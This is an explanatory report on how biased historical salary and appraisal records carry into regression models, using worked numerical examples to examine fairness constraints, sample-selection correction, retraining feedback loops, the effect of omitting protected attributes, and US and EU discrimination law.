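# How historical bias in training data carries into regression models, and the fairness constraints meant to counter it

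## Regression, historical records and the meanings of bias

A regression model predicts a number from other information. An employer might use one to suggest a starting salary or forecast an appraisal score, and a bank might use one to set the interest rate on a loan. The model's rule comes from historical records of what past employees earned, how managers rated them, or what past borrowers paid. If those records contain unfair differences, for example between men and women, the model can reproduce them for people the original decisions never affected. To counter this, computer scientists have proposed fairness constraints, which require a model's predictions to meet some condition, such as equal averages for both groups. Whether a constraint brings predictions closer to what would have been fair depends on what went wrong in the records, and people use the word "bias" for several different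 things that can go wrong.

### What a regression model predicts

The model's inputs, X, are the information it uses to make a prediction. For a salary model, these might be job grade, years of experience and weekly hours. The recorded outcome, Y, is the value in the historical data that the model is trained to match for each person. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic, such as gender or race, that should not put people at a disadvantage. It may or may not be among the inputs.

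Researchers mostly take the list of protected attributes from the law. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, lists the main grounds in European Council directives as race and ethnic origin, disability, age, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender and nationality. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that the relevant racial groups vary by place. They also note that most technical work handles one attribute at a time, although an employer can discriminate against Black women in a way that can't be detected by examining race and gender separately.

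Training a regression model means searching for the rule f whose predictions f(X) come closest to Y across the historical records. Closeness is usually measured by squared error, which is the difference between the prediction and the recorded outcome, squared and then averaged over all the records. Suppose three past employees had the same inputs and earned 30,000, 32,000 and 40,000. The model must then predict the same number for all three. If it predicts 32,000, it is right for one of them and misses the others by 2,000 and 8,000, so the squared errors add up to 68 million. If it predicts the average, 34,000, it misses all three, but the squared errors add up to 56 million, which is the lowest total any single prediction can achieve.

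A Carnegie Mellon University textbook chapter gives the general argument in a few lines. For any guess m,

E[(Y − m)²] = (E[Y] − m)² + Var(Y),

where E[Y] is the average of Y and Var(Y) is the spread of Y around that average. The guess has no effect on Var(Y). The best one can do is to make the other term zero, by setting m equal to E[Y]. Repeating the argument separately for each combination of inputs x gives the best possible rule:

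f*(x) = E[Y | X = x].

In words, the best prediction for a person with inputs x is the average recorded outcome among people with inputs x. Statisticians call f* the regression function. *Learning in Function Spaces* (2026) treats kernel methods, Gaussian processes and neural networks alike as ways of approximating it, so a more elaborate model may get nearer to the target, but the target is the same. (Real data seldom contain many people with identical inputs. A practical model fills the gaps by assuming some shape for the rule, such as a straight line, and by borrowing from people who are similar.)

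More data makes the estimate of the average recorded outcome more precise but does not change the average itself. According to the Carnegie Mellon University text, the expected squared error of a sample average of n independent records shrinks as Var(Y)/n. The regression function also does not explain why outcomes differ. Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes warn that the terms "independent" and "dependent" variables suggest a causal model which the mathematics does not assume. If people who took a career break earned less in the past, the model will predict lower earnings for the next person who took one, whatever the reason was.

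### Bias in an estimate and unfairness to a group

In statistics, bias is systematic estimation error, the gap between an estimator's average over many samples and the true value. Mitchell and colleagues remark in a footnote that it is a property of an estimator, not of data. In everyday use, bias means unfairness to a group, and a model can have either kind without the other. A model that overpredicts everybody's salary by 1,000 is statistically biased but treats no group worse than another. A model that estimates E[Y | X = x] without systematic error is statistically unbiased, but if the firm underpaid women for decades, the model may carry that underpayment forward in full.

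Mitchell and colleagues make a similar distinction within the loosely used term "biased data". They use "statistical bias" for a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is, and "societal bias" for objectionable social structures that appear even in accurate data. In their example, arrest records mismeasure crime differently by race where the police are racist, which is a statistical problem with a social cause. They argue that even a perfect measure of crime would reflect societal bias, because crime rates depend partly on what a society chooses to define as a crime.

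Suresh and Guttag (2019) offer a finer set of categories in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*. They distinguish seven sources of harm. Four arise while people build, evaluate or use a model, and the three that concern the data are representation bias, measurement bias and historical bias.

In one example, two colleagues at a hospital each train a model. The first model detects heart attacks but misses more of them in women. Its developer adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains it, and it improves. The second colleague is hiring laboratory technicians and trains a model on résumés and human ratings to predict candidates' suitability. It predicts that women are less suitable. He also adds many more records of women, but the predictions don't change because the new ratings come from the same kind of rater as the old ones.

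The heart-attack model suffered from representation bias, meaning that its data included too few people from some part of the population for the model to do well on them. The way an institution works can cause this shortage. Mitchell and colleagues observe that a bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them. Similarly, a firm's payroll file holds no salaries for the people it turned away.

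The hiring model suffered from measurement bias. Much of what people want to predict is not directly observable, so they record a substitute, such as a credit score for creditworthiness. Bias arises when the substitute is too crude, or when the method or accuracy of measurement varies between groups. When the substitute is the recorded outcome, the problem is label bias, meaning that Y departs from the intended quantity by different amounts for different groups. If every manager instead rates everyone half a point too low, all the predictions fall by half a point and the groups keep their relative positions. Purely random error is also fairly harmless. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their work, note that with enough data a model's parameters will converge to the values that correct measurement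 would have given. This is true of random error in the recorded outcome but not of all random error, since random error in an input shrinks the estimated effect of that input however much data one collects.

Suresh and Guttag write that historical bias can arise even with perfect measurement and sampling, "if the world as it is or was" leads to a model that does harm. An earlier version of their paper gives the example of an image search for "CEO" at a time when women held 5% of Fortune 500 chief executive posts. A results page with 5% women would be accurate, but not necessarily acceptable. The idea predates their term. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces a category of "preexisting" bias, rooted in social institutions and practices, to a 1996 paper by Friedman and Nissenbaum.

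This report uses "historical bias" slightly more broadly, for any unfair difference between groups that past decisions or conditions left in the data, whether or not the records are accurate. A single record can then show both historical bias and label bias. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that their own categories overlap.

### Appraisals, salaries and experience

An appraisal score records a manager's judgement of a person's work over a year, but the quantity of interest is how well the person actually worked. If managers give women lower scores than men for equally good work, the scores have label bias. They also have historical bias, because they record past unfairness. Replacing opinions with counts may not remove the bias. Suresh and Guttag describe factory sites where management counts workers' errors as a measure of quality. The most strictly monitored site will show the most errors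 even if its workers are no more careless than others, and management can then use the apparent excess to justify more monitoring.

A salary record can be accurate and still have label bias. Suppose a payroll file shows 38,000 because the firm paid 38,000. A finance department that wants to forecast next year's wage bill intends to predict pay, so the record is exactly right for that purpose. A personnel department deciding what to offer a new employee is using past pay as a measure of what the work is worth. If the firm paid women less than men for work of the same worth, the record is a biased measure of that worth. Label bias is therefore a relation between a record and its use, and nobody can detect it by inspecting the record alone. The historical bias is present under both uses, although the finance department may have no reason to correct for it in a forecast.

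In a harder case, suppose a firm pays strictly by experience, at the same rate for everyone, and more experience does make the work more valuable. But until recently the firm, or the whole trade, kept women out of the posts where people gain that experience, so women now earn less on average. No manager has misjudged anyone, and pay accurately measures the value of the work people currently do, so there is no label bias relative to that quantity. Yet the pay gap results from an exclusion that most people would call unfair.

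Following the philosopher John Rawls, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish a person's innate potential from the abilities the person has realised, and both of these from the measurements an employer takes. Measurement bias arises between realised ability and measurement. What they call "life's bias" arises earlier, between potential and realised ability, through unequal schools, parental connections and the like. They do not consider all of life's bias unjust. But if men and women with the same potential develop different abilities because the people around them acted on stereotypes, and if acting on stereotypes is wrong, the resulting difference is also unjust.

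More careful appraisal is a sensible response to distorted ratings, but it would do nothing for the women whom the trade kept from gaining experience, because even a perfect appraisal would find the same gap. Suresh and Guttag similarly write that better measurement or annotation may reduce measurement bias, whereas historical bias may call for a training sample that deliberately departs from the world as it was.

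### The fair outcome

Let Y* be the fair outcome, the value that would have been recorded without the unfair influence, under a stated view of what is unfair. When the goal is to predict Y*, label bias means that the average of Y − Y* differs between groups.

Under that definition, the value of Y* depends on which view is stated. In the case of the excluded women, someone who thinks pay should depend on the work people do now will set Y* equal to Y and see nothing to correct. Someone who thinks the exclusion should not keep lowering the women's pay will set Y* above Y for them, perhaps at what they would have earned with the experience they never got. The two disagree even though they accept all the same facts in the file. Credit reporting is a real example of such a choice. Mitchell and colleagues mention that a bankruptcy disappears from a credit report after seven or ten years, depending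 on its type. The bankruptcy happened, and the rule reflects a decision about how long it should count against someone.

Even where everyone agrees on which influence was unfair, Y* may remain uncertain. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, invents a society in which monthly pay follows the rule

salary = 1000 + 100 × (years of education) − 500 × (1 for an immigrant, 0 for a native).

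Suppose a native with ten years of education earns 2,000, an immigrant with the same education earns 1,500, and the difference is entirely due to prejudice. The fair salary for both is 2,000 if employers underpay immigrants, or 1,500 if they overpay natives. Žliobaitė suggests an average weighted by group size, which is 1,750 when the groups are equally large. This keeps the total wage bill unchanged, but it doesn't show that people deserved 1,750. A critic who thinks prejudice also kept immigrants out of school would reject all three figures, because each still lets education set pay.

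No dataset contains Y*, and no statistical procedure can recover it without an assumption of this kind. Philosophers still disagree about how to frame the choice. For instance, in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) wants to separate the fairness of a procedure from the justice of the resulting distribution.

### Fairness constraints

Psychometricians have studied whether educational tests predict performance fairly since the 1960s. Data-mining researchers took up the related problem of discriminatory records around 2008. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) examined the rules that software extracts from databases for decisions such as credit approval. They showed that removing discriminatory attributes is not enough when other information can serve as a proxy for them. In *Data mining for discrimination discovery*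 (2010), the same three researchers searched historical decision records for signs of discrimination. A parallel line of work, on prevention, tries to build models that do not discriminate even when trained on discriminatory data. Much of it dealt with yes-or-no decisions. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) presented the first study of linear regression under constraints that control the effect of an attribute such as gender. Their models minimise squared error while limiting group differences in the mean prediction or in the residuals, which are the gaps between recorded and predicted values.

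That is the general pattern. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022) describes the usual formulation as an optimisation problem: get the best predictive performance available subject to a quantitative fairness condition, for example a maximum difference in accuracy between groups. For regression one can write it as

minimise E[(Y − f(X))²] subject to D(f) ≤ ε,

where D(f) is some measure of the disparity between groups and ε is the tolerance. Setting ε to zero demands that the condition hold exactly. Developers can pursue the condition at any of three stages, by altering the training data, by changing the training procedure, or by adjusting a finished model. At whichever stage they do it, they need to know the protected attribute for the people in the data, since otherwise they cannot compute D, even if the finished model never uses that attribute as an input.

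The first half of the formula still contains Y, the recorded outcome. A constraint excludes some rules, so the lowest achievable error measured against Y can stay the same or rise, but never fall. Žliobaitė objects to reading that rise as accuracy lost to fairness, as many people do, because the measured accuracy is flawed if the test data are themselves discriminatory. In her invented society, predicting 1,500 for the immigrant with ten years of education matches the record and gives an error of zero, while predicting 2,000 gives a squared error of 250,000. If 2,000 is the fair salary, the score ranks the two predictions in the wrong order.

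## How bias in evaluations and salaries becomes bias in predictions

Write the recorded outcome as the fair outcome plus an error, Y = Y* + B. If a manager rates someone half a point too low, B is −0.5 for that person. Averages add up, so the regression function splits in two:

E[Y | X = x] = E[Y* | X = x] + E[B | X = x].

Training fits the model to the sum of the best prediction of the fair outcome and the average error in the records of past people with the same inputs. Nothing in the records separates these two terms.

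If managers' errors are random and average zero for any given inputs, the second term is zero and the model's target is the fair outcome. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard confirm this for linear regression in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024). But if managers rate women half a point lower than men for the same work, and gender is among the inputs, the second term is −0.5 for women and 0 for men, so the model reproduces the whole difference.

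B can arise without prejudice. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical data-entry firm that measures employees by their hours at work, though it could count how much each one enters. If women there work shorter hours but type faster, the hours understate their output.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested how bias in evaluations carries into predictions, using 1,112 applications to a master's program. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points each. They trained regression models on the altered scores and simulated admitting the top 20%. The bias at b = 2.5 is very large, because it shifts men's scores by 5 points relative to women's on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and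 17. At that level, the share of women admitted fell to practically zero, and the average true score of the admitted class fell because less qualified men displaced more qualified women. The models did not receive gender as an input, but the application texts revealed it.

### An invented firm

Half of a firm's staff are women. Fair pay, in thousands, is 30 + 2 × years of experience. The firm pays men this amount and women 6 less, so B is 0 for men and −6 for women. Experience has a variance of 4 in each group, so a typical employee's experience is about two years from the group's average.

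| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average experience (years) | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Average fair pay | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Average recorded pay | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Experience accounts for 4 of the recorded gap of 10, and bias accounts for the other 6. This assumes that experience is a fair reason for higher pay.

A regression model that receives both experience and gender learns the rule

predicted pay = 30 + 2 × years − 6 (if the person is a woman),

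which fits every record perfectly. (In the same way, a regression that Žliobaitė fitted to her invented society recovered the immigrants' deduction of 500 exactly.) When a man and a woman with ten years of experience apply tomorrow, the model will suggest 50 for him and 44 for her. Deleting gender from the inputs would not restore the fair rule, because experience itself carries some information about gender.

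Real salaries do not follow a formula exactly. Suppose each one also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 3. Among women with the same experience, the average error will typically be about 0.3 away from zero in a group of 100 and about 0.03 away in a group of 10,000. As the group grows, the random errors average out and the estimated deduction gets closer to 6, not to 0.

### Why the usual checks miss the bias

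Developers normally train a model on part of the records and measure its error on the rest. This catches a model that has only memorised its training data, but not one that has learned the payroll's bias, because the held-out salaries come from the same payroll. The biased model has zero error on them, while a model that predicted fair pay would be 6 too high for every woman, a squared error of 36 for women, or 18 averaged over all staff. A developer who chooses the model with the lower test error will therefore choose the biased one. Comparing errors by gender doesn't help either, because the biased model is equally accurate for men and women, while the fair model's predictions for women appear too high.

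Measured against fair pay, the scores are reversed, and the biased model has the error of 18. Mikhaeil and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear regression, the squared error of a model trained on a substitute outcome is at least that of a model trained on the true outcome plus the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. In the firm, the predictions differ by 6 for women and 0 for men, so the average squared difference is 18. Nobody can compute this figure from the payroll alone.

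In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe a well-intentioned company that trains a model to predict performance reviews from résumés, then runs standard fairness tests on held-out reviews. If the reviews are biased, the model can pass the tests and still be unfair. Fawkes and colleagues also examined the benchmark datasets that researchers use to test fairness methods, and found biased substitute outcomes in more than two thirds of them.

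Sometimes researchers do have both the biased and the true outcomes. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) uses a dataset from other researchers, who primed annotators against male students and had them predict whether students would pass an exam. The dataset also includes the actual exam results. The paper compares standard fairness methods with its own, which models the annotators' bias explicitly. Its method did better when tested against the actual results, but the standard methods wrongly appeared better when tested against the annotators' labels. The outcome here is pass or fail, not a number, but testing a regression model against biased labels can mislead in the same way.

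Held-out data can also mislead a developer about which inputs to use. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that an extra input can improve predictions of the recorded outcome while worsening predictions of the true one. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences to get the same record. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, he is less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested again. If so, a model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise his score when it should, if anything, lower it. This does not happen when errors in the recorded outcome are purely random, and more information then generally helps.

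Isley and colleagues found the same reversal in their admissions data. Models that used general-purpose numerical representations of the application texts had lower error on the biased scores, but a model restricted to 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant had the lowest error on the true scores.

Collecting more records, the other standard remedy, does not help either, as Suresh and Guttag's example of the laboratory technicians shows. In their formal version of the example, more records change only the sampling function, which picks the people, but not the measurement function, which turns the quantity of interest into a label.

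Measuring some cases again by a better method can correct the bias. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, studied LinkedIn job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. The labels passed a precision check, meaning that most jobs labelled remote really were remote. But the model had overlooked better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay difference between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small, and more postings would not have changed that. A blind audit of samples from both labelled groups corrected the estimate. That error was in an input rather than the recorded outcome, but the firm could similarly ask independent assessors to value a sample of men's and women's work.

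### Biased inputs and uneven underpayment

So far the firm's inputs have been accurate. Suppose instead that it sets pay for new recruits using their previous salary, and that their previous employers also paid women 6 less than was fair. If the recorded outcome were fair pay, a model with access to gender would learn to predict the previous salary, plus 6 for women, and its predictions would be right. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) makes the general point that when the outcome is accurate, including group membership lets a model correct a distorted input. In the paper's example, police arrest minorities more often than white people for the same drug offences, and a model given a defendant's race can learn to give such arrests less weight for Black defendants.

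The firm's recorded outcome, however, understates women's pay by 6, just as the previous salary does. The two are therefore equal for everybody, so the model learns to repeat the previous salary, and its coefficient on gender is exactly zero. An auditor who looked only at that coefficient would find no discrimination, even though every woman would still receive 6 too little.

Inputs can be biased even when no one has judged a person unfairly. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of using days worked in the past three years to measure job stability, which counts against women who took maternity leave.

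The underpayment may also grow with experience. Suppose the firm pays men 2 for each year of experience but women only 1.25. A woman with the average eight years still loses 6, and average recorded pay is still 50 for men and 40 for women. But a woman with two years loses 1.5, and a woman with twelve loses 9. Adding a flat 6 to women's predictions would correct too much for the woman with two years and too little for the woman with twelve.

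If the developer also assumes that a year of experience is worth the same for men and women, the bias affects predictions for men too. The best-fitting common value is 1.625 per year, halfway between the men's and women's values. The model then predicts 56.5 for a man with fourteen years of experience, who fairly earns 58, and 43.5 for a man with six years, who fairly earns 42. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn of this problem when errors in the outcome are correlated with an input, because the estimated effect of that input is then wrong for anyone to whom the model applies it.

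### Outcomes recorded only for selected people

A payroll contains only people the firm hired. Suppose hiring managers accepted women only when they seemed clearly better than men with the same experience, so that the women on the payroll deserve 3 more than the formula gives. If the firm pays each of them 6 less than she deserves, they will earn only 3 less than men with the same experience. Measuring disparity only among accepted people, which *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes as the naive approach, would therefore miss half of the underpayment.

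The economist James Heckman's classic two-step correction for sample selection bias needs the inputs of all applicants, including those the firm rejected. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (Du, Wu and Tong, 2021) combines this correction with fairness constraints.

The first step models the probability that the firm hires someone as Φ(x₁γ), where x₁ holds the inputs relevant to hiring, γ their coefficients, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For each hired person one then computes the inverse Mills ratio,

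λ = φ(x₁γ) / Φ(x₁γ),

where φ is the normal density. This ratio is large for people who had little chance of getting the job. If they got it anyway, they probably had something in their favour that the file doesn't show.

The second step fits a linear regression to the hired people, with λ as an extra input:

E[Y | x₂, hired] = x₂β + ρσλ.

Here x₂ contains the inputs for predicting pay, ρ is the correlation between the unrecorded influences on hiring and on pay, and σ is the spread of the unrecorded influences on pay. If ρ is zero, no correction is needed. Otherwise the extra term accounts for the effect of selection, so β describes all applicants, not just those hired.

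Du and colleagues tested this on data about community crime rates, law students' grades and criminal risk scores, after hiding the outcomes of about 30% of the training records. On the crime data, the correction alone cut the squared error on test data from 0.0923 to 0.0553. Without the correction, models with a fairness constraint satisfied it on the records with visible outcomes but not on the test data. In one comparison, the difference in squared error between groups was 0.0612 without the correction and 0.0162 with it.

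These results are encouraging, but the test was artificial. For example, the researchers hid the law students' outcomes according to year of birth, which is a much tidier basis for selection than a hiring manager's unrecorded impressions. The method also relies on normally distributed errors, and it works poorly when λ is nearly a combination of the other inputs. *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) notes that the method has important limitations for non-linear regression models. The applicants may also be a skewed group. Fawkes and colleagues point out that women may avoid applying to a firm they know has a history of discrimination.

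A more basic limitation is that the correction recovers what the firm would have paid all applicants, not what would have been fair. In the example, a successful correction changes the estimated deduction for women from 3 back to 6. This measures the firm's underpayment more accurately, which is useful for anyone who wants to remove it. But if the firm uses the corrected model to set salaries, an ordinary woman applicant gets an offer further below fair pay than she would have under the uncorrected model.

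### When predicted salaries become training data

Once the firm uses its model to set pay, the resulting salaries enter the payroll, and next year's model trains on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out what repeated retraining does under squared error. Suppose that, after model fₜ goes into use, the average recorded outcome for inputs x is a·s(x) + b·fₜ(x), where s is a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model. The best-fitting next model is then

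fₜ₊₁ = a·s + b·fₜ.

If b lies between −1 and 1, the influence of the first model shrinks by the factor b in every round.

In the firm, let a fraction b of each salary come from the model and the rest from managers' own judgement. Let dₜ be the model's deduction for women, and m the deduction in the managers' judgement. Then

dₜ₊₁ = b·dₜ + (1 − b)·m.

If the managers have become perfectly fair, m is 0, and with b at 0.5 the deduction falls from 6 to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. With b at 0.9, it is still about 2.1 after ten rounds. If the firm always pays exactly what the model predicts, b is 1 and the deduction stays at 6, even though no manager is biased any more. If the managers still underpay women by 6, the deduction stays at 6 whatever b is. Hardt's example of a stable signal is the intrinsic quality of an item, but the mathematics does not require the signal to be fair.

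Hardt also shows how to work out b from three successive models. If the deduction goes from 6 to 5 to 4.5, the second change is half the first, so b is one half and the deduction will approach 4. The firm could infer that its managers' own judgement is still biased by 4. The calculation fails if the managers' behaviour or their reliance on the model changes in the meantime.

In this simple loop, the deduction can persist or fade, but it never exceeds the larger of the first model's deduction and the managers' own. Bias can grow beyond that only if the predictions also affect something else, such as which events people record. Police, for instance, record more crime where predictions have already sent them. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used crime data from Baltimore, found that bias grew in most scenarios but not steadily.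 It could subside when reported crime moved to other neighbourhoods, then intensify again. In the firm, the gap could widen if underpaid women left sooner. If their average experience fell from eight years to seven, the part of the pay gap that experience explains would rise from 4 to 6, and the payroll data would not show that underpayment had caused the increase.

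## Why leaving gender or race out does not remove the bias

A salary model can still carry part of the payroll's underpayment of women into its predictions after gender is deleted from its inputs, because the other inputs contain information about who is a woman. Employers often delete gender and race because the law discourages using them and because it seems that a model cannot discriminate on information it doesn't have. The resulting group-blind model predicts the same salary for a man and a woman whose other inputs match.

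### The law on protected attributes

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as the invented firm's model does when it deducts 6 from a woman's salary. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group disproportionately and lacks an adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. in 1971. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, recount that Duke Power required a high-school diploma for promotion, which disadvantaged its Black employees and had little to do with competence in the new job. The ruling applied regardless of the employer's intent. Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination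 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026).

Deleting gender helps an employer answer a claim of disparate treatment, provided nobody chose the remaining inputs to disadvantage women, but it does not answer a claim of disparate impact, which concerns results.

The federal government has largely stopped bringing claims of disparate impact. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), an April 2025 executive order told all agencies to give such enforcement low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. The opinion called the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. Under the opinion, an employer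 only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless they are plainly irrational. The opinion also requires a person who sues to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and to identify an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. By October 2026, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

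The DOJ opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* adds that it binds only the EEOC. An employee could therefore still sue over a model that leaves out gender and race. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

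The most direct correction is legally contested. If the firm knew that it underpaid every woman by 6, it could add 6 to every woman's prediction and make pay exactly fair. But it would then be using gender to set salaries, and a man could call that disparate treatment. In a passage quoted by CBS News, the Office of Legal Counsel objects to disparate-impact liability mainly on the grounds that it pushes employers into race-based decisions to avoid being sued. Making group outcomes equal is also legally risky. Yeom and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has refused to treat equal group outcomes as a complete defence to a disparate-impact claim, and that enforcing equality regardless of possible justifications may itself count as intentional discrimination.

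Legal scholars disagree about when correcting a model for bias becomes racial preference. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) collects their positions. Pauline Kim argues that some methods of removing bias from a model are not discrimination and need no special scrutiny. Jason Bent thinks race-aware methods need the same justifications as affirmative action, and Sandra Mayson warns that using race in a model may be intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based university admissions, *Students for Fair Admissions*, did not settle the question for employers.

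European law also limits when developers may hold the sensitive data at all. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment and promotion, process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The special categories include ethnic origin, religion and health but not gender, which falls under the ordinary data-protection rules. The permission does not make it lawful to pay two people differently because of their ethnicity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it beyond high-risk systems.

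Žliobaitė writes that the lawyers she consulted strictly favored removing the protected attribute, even though researchers had already shown that removal does not solve the problem. She argues that developers need the attribute during training to work out how much of an observed inequality is justifiable, but that the finished model should not use it.

### What happens to the other coefficients

The reason is a standard result that statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Suppose recorded pay follows the rule

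Y = b₀ + b₁x + βs + random noise,

where x is a legitimate input such as education, s is 1 for members of the underpaid group and 0 for everyone else, and β is the effect of belonging to that group. A developer leaves out s and fits a straight line in x alone. The fitted line has

slope = b₁ + Δ,
intercept = b₀ + βs̄ − Δx̄,
where Δ = β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x),

and s̄ and x̄ are averages. The ratio Cov(x, s) / Var(x) is the slope one would get by using x to predict s. In effect, the line estimates the missing attribute from x and applies the deduction in proportion to that estimate. Δ is zero only if there was no deduction to begin with or if x is uncorrelated with group membership. Collecting more records does not reduce it.

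Žliobaitė's invented society, in which salary is 1000 + 100 × education − 500 for immigrants, shows the effect in ten records. The five immigrants have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 years of education, and the five natives have 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10, so the averages are 4 and 6.6. Across all ten people, the covariance between education and being an immigrant is −0.65 and the variance of education is 11.61. Δ is therefore −500 × (−0.65) / 11.61, or about 28, and the fitted line is

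salary = 602 + 128 × education,

which is the line that Žliobaitė reports. (Before rounding, the figures are 601.6 and 127.99.) A year of education now appears to be worth 128, although employers in this society pay 100 for it. The other 28 comes from the immigrants' deduction.

Žliobaitė concludes that removing the sensitive variable is likely to amplify discrimination, but whether it does depends on the comparison. Natives in the table earn 760 more than immigrants on average, and deleting ethnicity more than halves that gap, to about 333 in the predictions. Education accounts for only 260 of that. The remaining 73 is part of the original deduction, which immigrants now bear through their schooling instead of their ethnicity. Deleting ethnicity also hurts some natives. The native with one year of education earns 1,100 in the table but gets a prediction of 730, because immigrants in these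 records typically have little schooling.

In the invented firm, experience has a variance of 5 across all staff: 4 within each group, plus 1 because the group averages differ. Its covariance with being a woman is −0.5. With a deduction of 6, Δ is −6 × (−0.5) / 5 = 0.6, and the group-blind model becomes

predicted pay = 21.6 + 2.6 × years of experience.

The model's average prediction is 47.6 for men and 42.4 for women, a gap of 5.2. The fair gap was 4, so 1.2 of the original deduction of 6 remains, or one-fifth.

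One-fifth is also the squared correlation between experience and gender, meaning that experience explains 20% of the variation in gender. In linear regression generally, if bias lowers one group's pay by a fixed amount, the share of that amount that remains in the gap between the groups' average predictions equals the share of the variation in the protected attribute that the other inputs explain. If the firm added job titles, part-time hours and career breaks, and all the inputs together explained 90% of the variation in gender, 5.4 of the 6 would remain. A group-blind model trained on a biased payroll can thus become less fair as it receives more information.

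The firm could go further and delete experience too. The table compares the three models with fair pay, again in thousands.

| Inputs | Average for men | Average for women | Gap | Squared error against fair pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and gender | 50 | 40 | 10 | 18 |
| Experience only | 47.6 | 42.4 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| Neither | 45 | 45 | 0 | 29 |
| Fair pay, for comparison | 50 | 46 | 4 | 0 |

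Deleting gender reduces the error against fair pay from 18 to 10.8. Most of the remaining error arises because the predictions are too low on average. They average 45 because the payroll does, but fair pay averages 48. Women's predictions rise by 2.4 on average and men's fall by 2.4, so part of the correction comes from lowering men's predicted pay. The shortfall is largest for employees with little experience. Someone with five years should earn 40 but gets a prediction of 34.6, whatever their gender, and predictions don't reach fair pay until fourteen years. Deleting experience as well closes the gender gap completely, but the model then predicts 45 for everybody, and the error rises to 29.

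### Testing for proxies

In this firm, experience is both a legitimate reason for higher pay and a partial proxy for gender. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, separate the two roles by using the term "proxy discrimination" only when a neutral-looking input is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of its link with the protected group. In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership is probably a proxy for genetic risk, because it would stop predicting claims if the model included applicants' genetic information. Adding race to the model would not make membership any less predictive, so it is probably not a proxy for race, even if Black customers pay more as a result.

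The same check works on the firm's model. Adding gender lowers the coefficient on experience from 2.6 to 2, so 0.6 of the original coefficient came from experience acting as a proxy for gender.

Banning the obvious proxies is less promising. Prince and Schwarcz argue that if a protected trait has predictive power that no permitted input captures more directly, a model with enough data will use less intuitive proxies for it. Fagan gives the example of a bank that is barred from refusing loans because of marital status. In the bank's model, a changed surname and the number of joint accounts predict default, but only because they indicate divorce.

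Fagan proposes that decision-makers should remove a proxy whenever doing so does not reduce accuracy. This is reasonable if the records are right, but the biased model looks more accurate when measured against the firm's payroll. Deleting gender raises the error on held-out records from 0 to 7.2, so Fagan's rule would not require it. The Office of Legal Counsel's demand for an equally effective alternative has the same problem. If an employee proposed the rule that predicts fair pay, a court that measured effectiveness against the firm's payroll would find it less effective than the biased model.

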